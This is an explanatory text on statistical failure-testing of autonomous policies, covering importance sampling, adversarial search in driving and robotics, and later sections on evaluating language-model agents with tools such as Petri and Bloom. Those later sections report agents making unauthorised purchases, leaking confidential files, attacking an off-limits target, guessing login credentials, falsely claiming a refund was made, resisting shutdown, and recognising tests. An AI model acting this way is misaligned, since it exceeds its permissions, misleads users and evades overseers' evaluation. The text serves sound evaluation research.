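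This is *selection bias*. A tester who picks scenarios for their bad results picks unlucky ones along with difficult ones. To remove the bias, the tester can rerun the policy in the selected scenarios with new random events and use only the new results. In the example, the success rate returns to about 95%, and only one or two of the 115 scenarios again have seven or fewer successes. Averaging the old and new runs would give 82% and keep half of the bias.

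### Rerunning the selected scenarios

Suppose instead that 50 of the 10,000 scenarios really are hard, and the policy succeeds in them only half the time.

| | Hard scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 50 | 9,950 |
| Seven successes or fewer in the first ten runs | 47 | 114 |
| Seven or fewer again in ten fresh runs | 45 | 1 |

The reruns raise the share of hard scenarios in the selection from 29% to 97%. They take about 1,600 runs, compared with 100,000 for the first pass.

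However, ten reruns without a failure do not show that a scenario is safe. A policy that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten, and it takes about 30 reruns to bring that chance down to 4%. For a serious failure, the tester can first replay the original random seed to see what went wrong, then use new seeds to measure how often the failure happens.

If neither the simulator nor the policy has any randomness, every rerun gives the same result, so the tester can change the scenario slightly instead. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. Their adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. When they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away without retraining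 the adversary, the truck collided in every run. The adversary could still adapt its errors to the new distance, so these runs confirm a general weakness to such errors, but they don't show that one exact sequence of errors would cause a collision at each distance.

Picking the policy with the fewest observed failures also tends to make its failure rate look lower than it is. If 50 policies each average five failures per test, about two of them will show one failure or none, and a developer who picks the best record will pick one of those. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the lowest failure rates among its training rounds may be too optimistic for this reason. Testing the chosen policy again and using only the new results corrects the bias.

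### The worst levels for each policy

Rutherford and colleagues built fresh runs into a procedure for comparing trained policies:

1. They draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
2. The policy plays each level ten times.
3. They select the α% of levels on which it did worst.
4. The policy plays the selected levels again, and they report its average success rate in the new runs.

Each policy is evaluated on its own worst levels. At α = 100%, the result is the average over all levels. Smaller values of α limit the average to the levels where the policy does worst. Financial analysts use a similar measure, called conditional value at risk, for the average loss in the worst cases.

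For the simulated wheeled robot, all the training methods performed similarly at α = 100%. On the worst levels, training on levels with high learnability clearly beat training on random levels, PLR and ACCEL over a wide range of α. In grid mazes, most methods scored about the same on a hand-designed test set, but training for learnability was again clearly ahead on the worst levels. It also beat PLR and training on random levels in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. An average or a small set of hand-made tests would have hidden most of these differences.

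The results depend on the distribution that supplies the levels. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of obstacles, learnability still performed best with the wheeled robot, but the methods performed very similarly in the mazes.

With ten runs per level, the procedure can also select the wrong levels. With the 50 hard scenarios described earlier and α = 1%, the policy succeeds in about 59% of the first runs on the selected levels and 75% of the fresh ones. Its true success rate on the hardest 100 levels is 72.5%. The fresh runs remove most of the error but leave the estimate slightly too high. The procedure is also unsuited to very rare failures, because a fault that affects one level in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000 random levels.

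### Why a search's hit rate is not a failure rate

The share of a search's runs that end in failure depends on which situations it tries. Warner and colleagues tested the truck in three ways. Random sampling drew the position errors from an assumed noise model. Adaptive stress testing (AST) trained an adversary to choose the errors. DiFS trained a diffusion model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the test.

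| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 300 | 95% |
| DiFS | 300 | 3% |

All three rows are about the same planner, but only the random runs give direct evidence of its failure rate. By the rule of three, that rate is below about 0.15% under the noise model. The AST collisions needed much less probable errors than the DiFS collisions, with average log-likelihoods of −2,870 and −1,491 respectively. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s².

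### Correcting for where the search looked

*Importance sampling* recovers the failure rate from a biased set of runs. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use, Q(x) the probability that the tester's program draws it, and f(x) the policy's chance of failing in it. The failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from Q, in which each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the *importance weight*, w(x). After n runs, with cᵢ equal to 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

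p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Over many repeated tests, p̂ averages to the true p for any Q that gives some probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail.

Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard, the policy fails in 10% of those, and it never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The tester draws half of 1,000 runs from the hard scenarios, which makes them 50 times as common as in real use. Each failure therefore gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 500 hard runs produce about 50 failures, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%, which is 50 times too high.

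With plain random sampling, 1,000 runs would produce one failure on average, and the standard error would be as large as the failure rate. With the weights, the standard error is 14% of the failure rate. Plain sampling would need about 53,000 runs to match that precision.

The tester has to know Q to compute the weights. An evolutionary search or a language model does not supply the probability with which it proposed a scenario, so its runs cannot be weighted. The failures it finds can still guide the choice of Q for a new set of runs. Multilevel splitting, described earlier, also estimates a failure probability while concentrating runs near failure.

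### How often to sample each scenario

Sampling scenarios in proportion to their chance of causing a failure can eliminate the whole advantage. Suppose the policy in the example also fails in one ordinary scenario in 10,000, which raises the total failure rate to about 0.11%. The table gives the number of runs needed for a standard error equal to 10% of that rate.

| How the tester chooses the runs | Share from hard scenarios | Runs needed |
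|---|---|---|
| As often as in real use | 1% | 91,000 |
| In proportion to P(x)√f(x) | 24% | 14,000 |
| Half and half | 50% | 18,000 |
| In proportion to P(x)f(x) | 91% | 91,000 |

Sampling in proportion to P(x)f(x) produces many more failures than plain sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. Ordinary scenarios are so rare in the sample that each failure in one has a weight of 11, so the estimate changes a lot depending on whether one or two of these turn up. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) makes the general point that more frequent failures do not necessarily give a better estimate than plain sampling.

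Uesato and colleagues prove that the square-root rule in the second row gives the lowest possible variance when the same scenario can end in success or failure. They apply it with the failure predictor learned from the agent's training records:

1. The program draws a scenario x from the distribution expected in use and accepts it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is now the predicted chance of failure. It repeats this until it accepts one.
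2. The target runs once in the accepted scenario. If it fails, the program adds 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After n runs, the program divides the total by n and multiplies by Z, the average of √f over a large number of scenarios drawn from the distribution expected in use.

A scenario with a predicted failure chance of 4% has a 20% chance of being accepted, and a failure there adds 5 to the total. A scenario with a predicted failure chance of 0.01% has a 1% chance of being accepted, and a failure there adds 100. Calculating Z needs no simulation. If every prediction is four times too high, each failure adds half as much to the total but Z doubles, so the two errors cancel.

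Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value with 95% reliability. They measured the true rates separately, with 5 million plain runs for the racing car and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Agent | Plain sampling | With the failure predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | About 15 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

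The reduction in runs is much smaller than for finding a single failure, where searching with the same predictor took about 3,000 times fewer humanoid runs than random sampling. An estimate has to account for every region where the humanoid falls, not just one.

### Failures that the search rarely samples

Suppose a van hides a cyclist in one scenario in 1,000 and the policy hits the cyclist half the time, but the predictor rates these scenarios as safe. The program then draws them only once in 100,000 runs, so each has a weight of 100. The hard scenarios from the first example contribute 0.1% to the failure rate and the cyclist scenarios contribute 0.05%, for a total of 0.15%.

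A test of 1,000 runs has a 99.5% chance of containing no cyclist failures, in which case the estimate is about 0.1%, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the remaining 0.5% of tests, a single cyclist failure adds 100/1,000, or 10 percentage points, to the estimate. The estimates average out to the correct value over many tests, but almost every test gives an estimate that is a third too low.

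*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that such underestimates can go undetected because the runs contain no sign of the region they missed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that their predictor sampled all the important failures, since their estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. They could check this against millions of plain runs, but a tester without that reference might mistake consistent underestimates for accurate ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in sampling rare outputs from language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the rare outputs have become more frequent.

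One protection is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the distribution expected in use. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. The cyclists would still be missing from most tests of 1,000 runs, but in a test of 100,000, these plain runs alone would produce about five cyclist failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest using half the runs for plain sampling. If those runs produce several failures, the tester uses the estimate from them, and otherwise uses the weighted estimate. At worst, this needs twice as many runs as plain sampling alone.

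*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides guarantees for a finite number of weighted runs, using an inequality that takes both the observed variance and the largest possible weight into account. In a common form of this inequality, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

p̂ + √(2V·ln 40/n) + 7M·ln 40/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes and M the largest weight. In the half-and-half example with 1,000 runs, the ordinary scenarios have a weight of 1.98, and the limit comes to 1.8%, or 18 times the estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the last term. The guarantee allows for failures in ordinary scenarios that the tester never saw, so it needs many more runs to become useful.

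### Tests of road vehicles and robots

The largest applications are in driving. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that trains simulated drivers to perform dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments when a driver's decision affects safety. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the required test miles by 99.99%. That would reduce the 300 million miles needed by Uesato and colleagues' imaginary company to 30,000.

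The team tested a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. Using a real car avoids errors from simulating its steering and brakes. But its cameras cannot detect virtual vehicles, so the test cannot reveal whether the car would have overlooked a real one.

Leaving the probabilities unchanged at uneventful moments also helps limit the variance of the weights. A run's weight is the product of the weights at its steps. Suppose a tester changes the probabilities at every step, and each step's weight is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The product still averages 1, but its variance over n steps is 1.25ⁿ − 1, which is about 8 for ten steps and 5 billion for 100. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also notes that the variance grows roughly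 exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a well-chosen Q reduces it.

He et al. limited the number of biased steps in their tests of Go2, a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. They chose more dangerous terrain only when the predicted risk was high enough and the accumulated weight was not too extreme, and otherwise chose terrain at random. They estimated from about 120,000 weighted runs that the original policy failed in 0.036% of cases. The weighted runs contained at least 681 failures, whereas plain sampling would have produced about 43 in the same number of runs.

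They also tested a physical robot arm that places a banana on a plate. The original policy's weighted failure rate over 50 trials was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. To describe how uneven the weights were, He and colleagues report an *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same. Here it was only 12.4, and they call the estimates imprecise.

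A low effective sample size is a warning, but it does not measure the precision of an estimated failure rate, which depends on how the weights vary among the failures. In the half-and-half example, the effective sample size of 1,000 runs is only 510, yet those runs estimate the failure rate as precisely as 53,000 plain runs would. The width of the interval suggests that the 50 trials with the robot arm were about as informative as 140 plain trials. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the same 50 trials, and resampling cannot add a kind of failure that never occurred in them.

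### When the assumed distribution or the simulator is wrong

An estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the scenario frequencies used to calculate it. In the first example, if hard scenarios actually make up 2% of real driving instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. More runs would not reveal the error, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

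The tester can make the estimate easier to correct by reporting a failure rate for each kind of scenario. With Pₖ for the frequency of kind k and fₖ for the policy's failure rate in it,

p = Σ Pₖfₖ.

Anyone with better frequencies, or frequencies for another city, can then recalculate p without running the simulator again. This works if the scenarios within each kind are similar in both places. A category such as "pedestrian crossing" is too broad if parked vans hide most crossings in one city but not in the other.

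The estimates by He and colleagues apply to a fixed pool of candidate scenarios, which, as they point out, may not match the conditions in which a robot will work. Warner and colleagues assumed a noise model for the truck's sensors instead of measuring their real errors. In this model, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 metres at 50 metres. They treat this as an upper limit and argue that a truck whose sensor errors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest.

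That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise model draws a new error at every step, so errors tend to cancel. A real sensor might place the other vehicle 1 metre too far away for three seconds. Each error would be well within the limit, but together they could endanger the truck more than larger errors that change direction.

Errors in the simulator work in both directions. Let p_sim be the failure rate in simulation, r the share of simulated failures that would also happen in reality, and m the share of simulated passes that would be failures in reality. The real failure rate is

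p_real = r · p_sim + m · (1 − p_sim).

If p_sim is 0.1%, r is 80% and m is 0.05%, the real rate is 0.13%, and failures that the simulation missed account for more than a third of it. Simulated failures that disappear in reality are fairly easy to find, because the tester can repeat a sample of the simulated failures on a test track or in a more accurate simulator. Missed failures are harder to find, because showing that m is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 real runs without a failure.

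### What a search without failures can show

A search that finds no failures does not give an upper limit on the failure rate, because it does not sample scenarios from the distribution expected in use. All 10,000 runs might have fallen in one safe region of the scenario space. Lee and colleagues point out that falsification generally cannot prove the absence of failures. Formal verification can, but it is hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often have to use simplified models.

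When Uesato and colleagues replayed old training failures, one of the five humanoids passed every replay. A tester who relied on these replays alone might have declared that humanoid safe, but random sampling and the failure predictor both found cases where it fell.

Random testing can be just as uninformative. Uesato and colleagues also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Dividing 500,000 episodes equally would give each version 10,000. A version that falls once in 30,000 episodes would then have a 72% chance of never falling during the test, and one that falls once in 110,000 would have a 91% chance. The estimator based on the failure predictor quickly found failures in the weaker versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as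 reliable as the one random testing selected.

#### A random baseline with the same budget

A search that finds no failures is more credible if random sampling with the same budget also finds none. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate from the random runs, but it can't be applied to the search's own runs. If the random runs do find failures, the search has missed ones that are easy to find. The budget should include any runs used to train the adversary.

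The comparison has to treat both methods alike. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an evaluation of MORLOT, a learned adversary that its developers had found to be better than random testing. By default, the published code turned off the simulator's collision sensors and inferred collisions from distances alone, which missed many of the collisions that random testing caused. The table gives the average number of violations, including collisions and lane departures, across 20 four-hour tests.

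| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 15.4 | 5.5 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

With the sensors on, random testing did as well as MORLOT. Giamattei and colleagues then built a new adversary with a simpler reward and a different learning algorithm, and it beat random testing. MORLOT's failure to do so was therefore evidence against its design rather than against learned adversaries in general.

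*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that repeatedly alter or generate test scenarios. It found that earlier studies often left out random testing, although random testing beat many of the proposed methods on simple tasks. Guided search became more important in complex environments. MDPFuzz, one of the five, found the most crashes in all three of the study's tasks, whereas Mazouni and colleagues had found it no better than random testing in two of their own tasks. A method's results on other systems are therefore a poor substitute for comparing it with a baseline on the system under test.

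#### Planted faults and several searches

The tester can plant faults in copies of the target to measure what a search can find. One copy might ignore pedestrians who turn back halfway across the road, and another might brake half a second late in heavy rain. The tester then runs the search on each copy with the same settings and budget as in the real test.

Suppose that a search finds such a fault 90% of the time, and that before the test the tester thought a similar fault in the target was as likely as not. After a null result, the probability of a fault is

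0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the search finds only 20% of the planted faults, the same null result lowers the probability from 50% to just 44%.

The recovery rate is also an estimate. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% lower limit on its recovery rate is 72%. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. Planted faults should therefore be about as rare as the ones the tester is worried about, because a search that finds failures occurring in one scenario in 100 may still miss those occurring in one in 100,000. The tester can also run the search on an old version of the agent to see whether it finds faults that developers have since fixed. These faults are useful because they occurred naturally.

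Planted faults can also expose bad search settings. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST, it caused collisions in 96% of runs at one learning rate, but in only 3% at a rate about three times higher or six times lower. With a slightly more robust planner, a search at either of those two other rates might have found no collisions.

Using several search methods lowers the risk of missing a failure because of one method's weakness. If three searches each miss a certain fault 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if all three maximise the same flawed score, they may miss it together, and the figure could be close to 30%. The methods should therefore differ in their scores and starting points as well as their algorithms. Kang and colleagues found that methods that explored differently complemented one another. MDPFuzz found the most crashes,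 while a method that rewards unfamiliar behaviour found more varied ones.

The searches also have to adapt to their target. The original KataGo adversary lost 400 straight games to the May 2023 version, which puts its win rate below 0.75% by the rule of three. That limit was correct for the original adversary, but the retrained one won almost half its games.

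## Applying the procedure to language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or an email program. A scenario for it consists of the task, the documents and tools it can use, and often a simulated user who answers its messages. The target policy is the model together with its *system prompt* and its *scaffold* (or harness). The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the scaffold is the software that executes the model's tool calls and determines when a run ends.

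Changing any of these parts creates a different target. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated office software. The model caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of runs. The rate fell to 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. To learn how a product behaves, a tester therefore has to test the model with the product's own prompt and scaffold.

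The adversary is usually a second language model that writes scenarios and revises them after seeing what the agent does. It often also acts as the simulator, playing the user and making up the tools' responses. A program can detect some failures by inspecting the files or records the agent leaves. For others, such as misleading the user, a grading model (or *judge*) reads the transcript and scores it.

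Searching can reveal failures in language-model agents that a fixed set of tests misses, as it can with cars and aircraft. *CART* (2026) used existing test cases as starting points for an adaptive search. The search usually produced a higher failure rate than replaying the cases unchanged, although the effect differed between targets.

Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied MAP-Elites, the grid-based search used on the football team, to prompts. One language model rewrites a prompt from the archive, and another compares the target's replies to decide whether the new prompt replaces the one in its cell. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the method helped test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models. Rainbow Teaming was designed for prompts and replies, but an agent can also fail through a long series of actions.

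### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for exploring how a model behaves over many steps. It works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation and what to look for in it.
2. An auditor model writes the target's system prompt and first message, and invents tools for it.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's result or writes the user's next message, depending on what the target did.
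4. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
5. A judge picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instructions.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, producing 555 transcripts per target, and the same five scored every transcript, producing 2,775 scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the seeds invite each behaviour.

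One of the failures was whistleblowing. Some targets sent confidential information to outsiders after finding apparent wrongdoing in an organisation's files. When Anthropic varied one feature of the scenario at a time, targets leaked information more often if they were working autonomously or if the organisation's leaders were involved. Some still leaked it when the files stated that the activity was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These targets may have been following a familiar story, which makes it hard to predict what they would do in a real company.

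Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds software for evaluating AI.

### Bloom

Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. One agent studies a description of the behaviour and writes scenarios that might produce it. Another runs the scenarios, playing the user and the tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least 7. The agent running a scenario adapts to the target's replies, but Bloom does not use the results of one scenario to design the next, so it is less of a search than Petri.

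Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as judges. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in all.

Another test of Bloom used ten copies of Claude models that had been instructed to behave in odd ways, such as flattering users. Bloom separated nine of the ten from the ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. Because the planted behaviours were meant to appear regularly, the result is little evidence that Bloom would detect a rare fault.

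The choice of adversary, the model that runs the conversations, made a large difference. For one planted behaviour, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about 6 points with most adversaries but only 1 point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate can therefore result from a weak adversary as well as from a well-behaved target.

When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, the scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages, where learnability is also highest.

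### Generating difficult tasks that a program can check

Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or whether an agent has finished a task, because the judge may not be able to tell. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, generate tasks that mostly come with a checking program. Their method starts from an existing task that the agent has failed:

1. A builder model changes the task's setting or practical demands but keeps the question and the required outcome.
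2. The program runs a reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. A reviewing model then compares the instructions with the checker.
3. The target attempts the task. If it fails, a language model describes the mistake, the condition that triggered it and what the target should have done.
4. The builder writes three new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. The target attempts these too.
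5. After the search, the program groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of 15 models and seven scaffolds. They generated 347 environments from 14 tasks and collected 1,244 failures, which yielded 536 descriptions. In one group of failures, agents planned a necessary action but never took it. In another, they kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the required file.

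The fourth step tests whether a failure reflects a general weakness of the agent or is specific to one task. Of the 94 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested on at least three new tasks, 20 recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks, 26 recurred less often and 48 did not recur at all.

But the test can also miss real weaknesses. Suppose an error occurs in 20% of attempts, and the agent attempts each of three new tasks three times. The error has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in a given task. The method would then classify the error as a general behaviour 48% of the time and as specific to the original task 13% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would classify the evidence as weak.

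Two people reviewed the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. This supports the descriptions, but it does not measure how often the checker wrongly failed an agent.

Huang and colleagues compared several agents on the same five environments, with 18 runs per agent. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. With so few runs, the 95% interval for Kimi K3 extends from 9% to 45%. The environments were also chosen because the agents' failure rates differed on them, so these rates do not estimate how often the agents fail in ordinary use.

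### What a reference solution can miss

A reference solution shows that at least one sequence of actions passes the checker. However, its author may know things that the agent does not, as the driving expert does when it reads hidden pedestrians' positions from the simulator's memory. If the checker requires a column called "total_gbp" and the instructions never mention it, the reference solution will still pass.

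Huang and colleagues found that such problems are common. In 1,451 rounds of task building, running the reference solution and the inactive agent eliminated 349 candidates. The reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The table lists the reviewing model's main findings, with the most likely consequence of each fault in the last column. Some tasks had several faults.

| Fault | Rounds | Likely consequence |
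|---|---|---|
| A shortcut passes without the intended work | 565 | False pass |
| The checker does not test the requested outcome | 323 | False pass or false failure |
| The checker has a requirement that the instructions omit | 255 | False failure |
| The instructions leave out a rule needed for the task | 220 | False failure |
| Nobody could follow the instructions as written | 92 | False failure |
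| The environment reveals the solution | 51 | False pass |

Unstated requirements appeared in about 18% of rounds. If the same share of the tasks given to a target agent had unstated requirements, and the agent failed all of those and 30% of the rest, about 42% of the recorded failures would be false. The calculation is the same as for unsolvable driving scenarios.

People can provide a more independent check if they have the same information as the agent. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), placing one misleading article at the top of the search results reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. People used the same search tool to answer a sample of the same questions, and their answers showed that the other articles contained enough evidence for a correct answer.

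### A refund that the agent was right not to make

Suppose an agent works for an online shop, and a user asks it to refund Dana Lee's duplicate £40 charge. The order search returns one customer named Dana Lee, whose order number is 1042. The checker passes the run if the shop's records show a single £40 refund, on order 1042.

The adversary makes the task harder by adding a second Dana Lee with a duplicate £40 charge on order 1077, but leaves the checker unchanged. The agent asks which customer the user means. The simulated user has no further information, so the run ends without a refund and the checker records a failure. But asking was the right response, because the request didn't identify the customer.

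The checks on the reference solution do not reveal the problem. The reference solution still refunds order 1042 because its author knows the number, and an agent that does nothing still fails. The checks can also miss the fault if the adversary breaks the order search so that it always returns an error, because the reference solution may skip the search and go straight to the refund.

| Scenario | What the agent does | Original checker | Corrected checker |
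|---|---|---|---|
| One Dana Lee | Refunds order 1042 | Pass | Pass |
| Two Dana Lees | Asks which one | Fail | Pass |
| Two Dana Lees | Guesses, and happens to choose order 1042 | Pass | Fail |
| Order search broken | Reports that it could not make the refund | Fail | Pass |
| Order search broken | Tells the user that it has made the refund | Fail | Fail |

The original checker is wrong in three of the five cases, and in one of them it rewards a reckless guess. The tester could add Dana Lee's email address to the request, which would make the original outcome achievable, or rewrite the checker to accept a sensible question or an honest report. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) regenerates the expected actions and the scoring criteria whenever it replaces a tool's response with an error or with several plausible matches.

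Breaking a tool is a fair test if the agent can still pass without it. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, disabled the search tool, and recorded whether the final answer acknowledged this. Every model could have passed by admitting that it had not been able to search, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### Impossible tasks and conflicting instructions

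Some scenarios put the user's request in conflict with a rule, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company. The agent may then have no acceptable way to complete the task. The scenario is still solvable, in the sense used for driving, if the agent can take some other acceptable action, such as refusing, asking for permission or reporting the problem. OpenAI applied a stricter standard in its simulated offices by making sure that every task could be completed safely.

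In another test, OpenAI chose the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, some of which may have been impossible. It also planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. An agent could pass without solving the problem if it left the test equipment alone, so the low success rate does not make the test unfair.

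Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that begin at a login screen but provide no password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess or find login details in every run. A checker that tested only for task completion would count a successful guess as a pass and an honest report that the password was missing as a failure.

### Errors by the grading model

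Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of acceptable runs. If the agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 90 real failures and 198 acceptable runs, so only 31% of the flagged runs are failures. An adversary that optimises for the judge's score can make this worse by finding situations in which the judge wrongly flags acceptable runs.

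Rerunning a scenario helps reduce the effect of luck, but it does not correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. To catch such mistakes, the tester can give the transcripts to a judge that was not used in the search. The tester can also have people read a sample of the flagged runs, and of the unflagged runs in case the judge missed failures.

Judges are not fully consistent. When Anthropic had a judge score the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Some judges may also favour related models. GPT-5 rated three of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Hiding the target's identity and using judges from several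 companies should reduce this bias.

How closely a model's scores match human scores depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the higher correlation is roughly 0.72 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues had also refined their prompts by looking at mistakes these two models made, which may have raised the models' correlations.

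A high correlation shows that the judge ranks transcripts much as people do, but the elicitation rate depends on a threshold. If a judge scored every transcript one point too high, the correlation would not change, but runs that deserved a 6 would count as failures. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, so people most need to read the runs near the threshold.

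The accuracy of a judge's scores also depends on how the tester asks for them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand. A judge that scored one dimension at a time agreed with the labels more closely than Petri's default judge, which scores every dimension at once.

### Targets that recognise a test

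A language model can sometimes detect that a scenario is a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It may then behave better than it would in real use, or treat the scenario as fiction and play along.

Simulated scenarios contain many clues that they are simulated. In one Petri transcript, the messages were dated 2024, although some of the models under test had been trained on later data. Anthropic also found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a collection of real conversations.

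Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the problem in two ways. They recorded how often the target mentions that it may be in a test, which misses any unstated suspicion. They also showed another copy of the target model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. If the model could not tell audits from real use, the rate would be about 50%.

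They then made the audits more realistic. Before each step, the auditor drafted four possible actions and revised them using criticism from a copy of the target model, which also chose the most realistic version.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, revised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

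The revisions helped with every target, but all four models could still usually pick out the audit. In a separate study, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted the target to cheat on a coding task. But the task itself can reveal the audit, and in scenarios with very high stakes, the main obstacle became how implausible the situation was.

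Searching harder for failures can make scenarios less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues used about the same amount of computing for longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The most worrying branch contained worse behaviour than the audits with revised actions, but was far less realistic. As with simulated traffic, a tester who keeps only the worst failures may select situations that would never occur.

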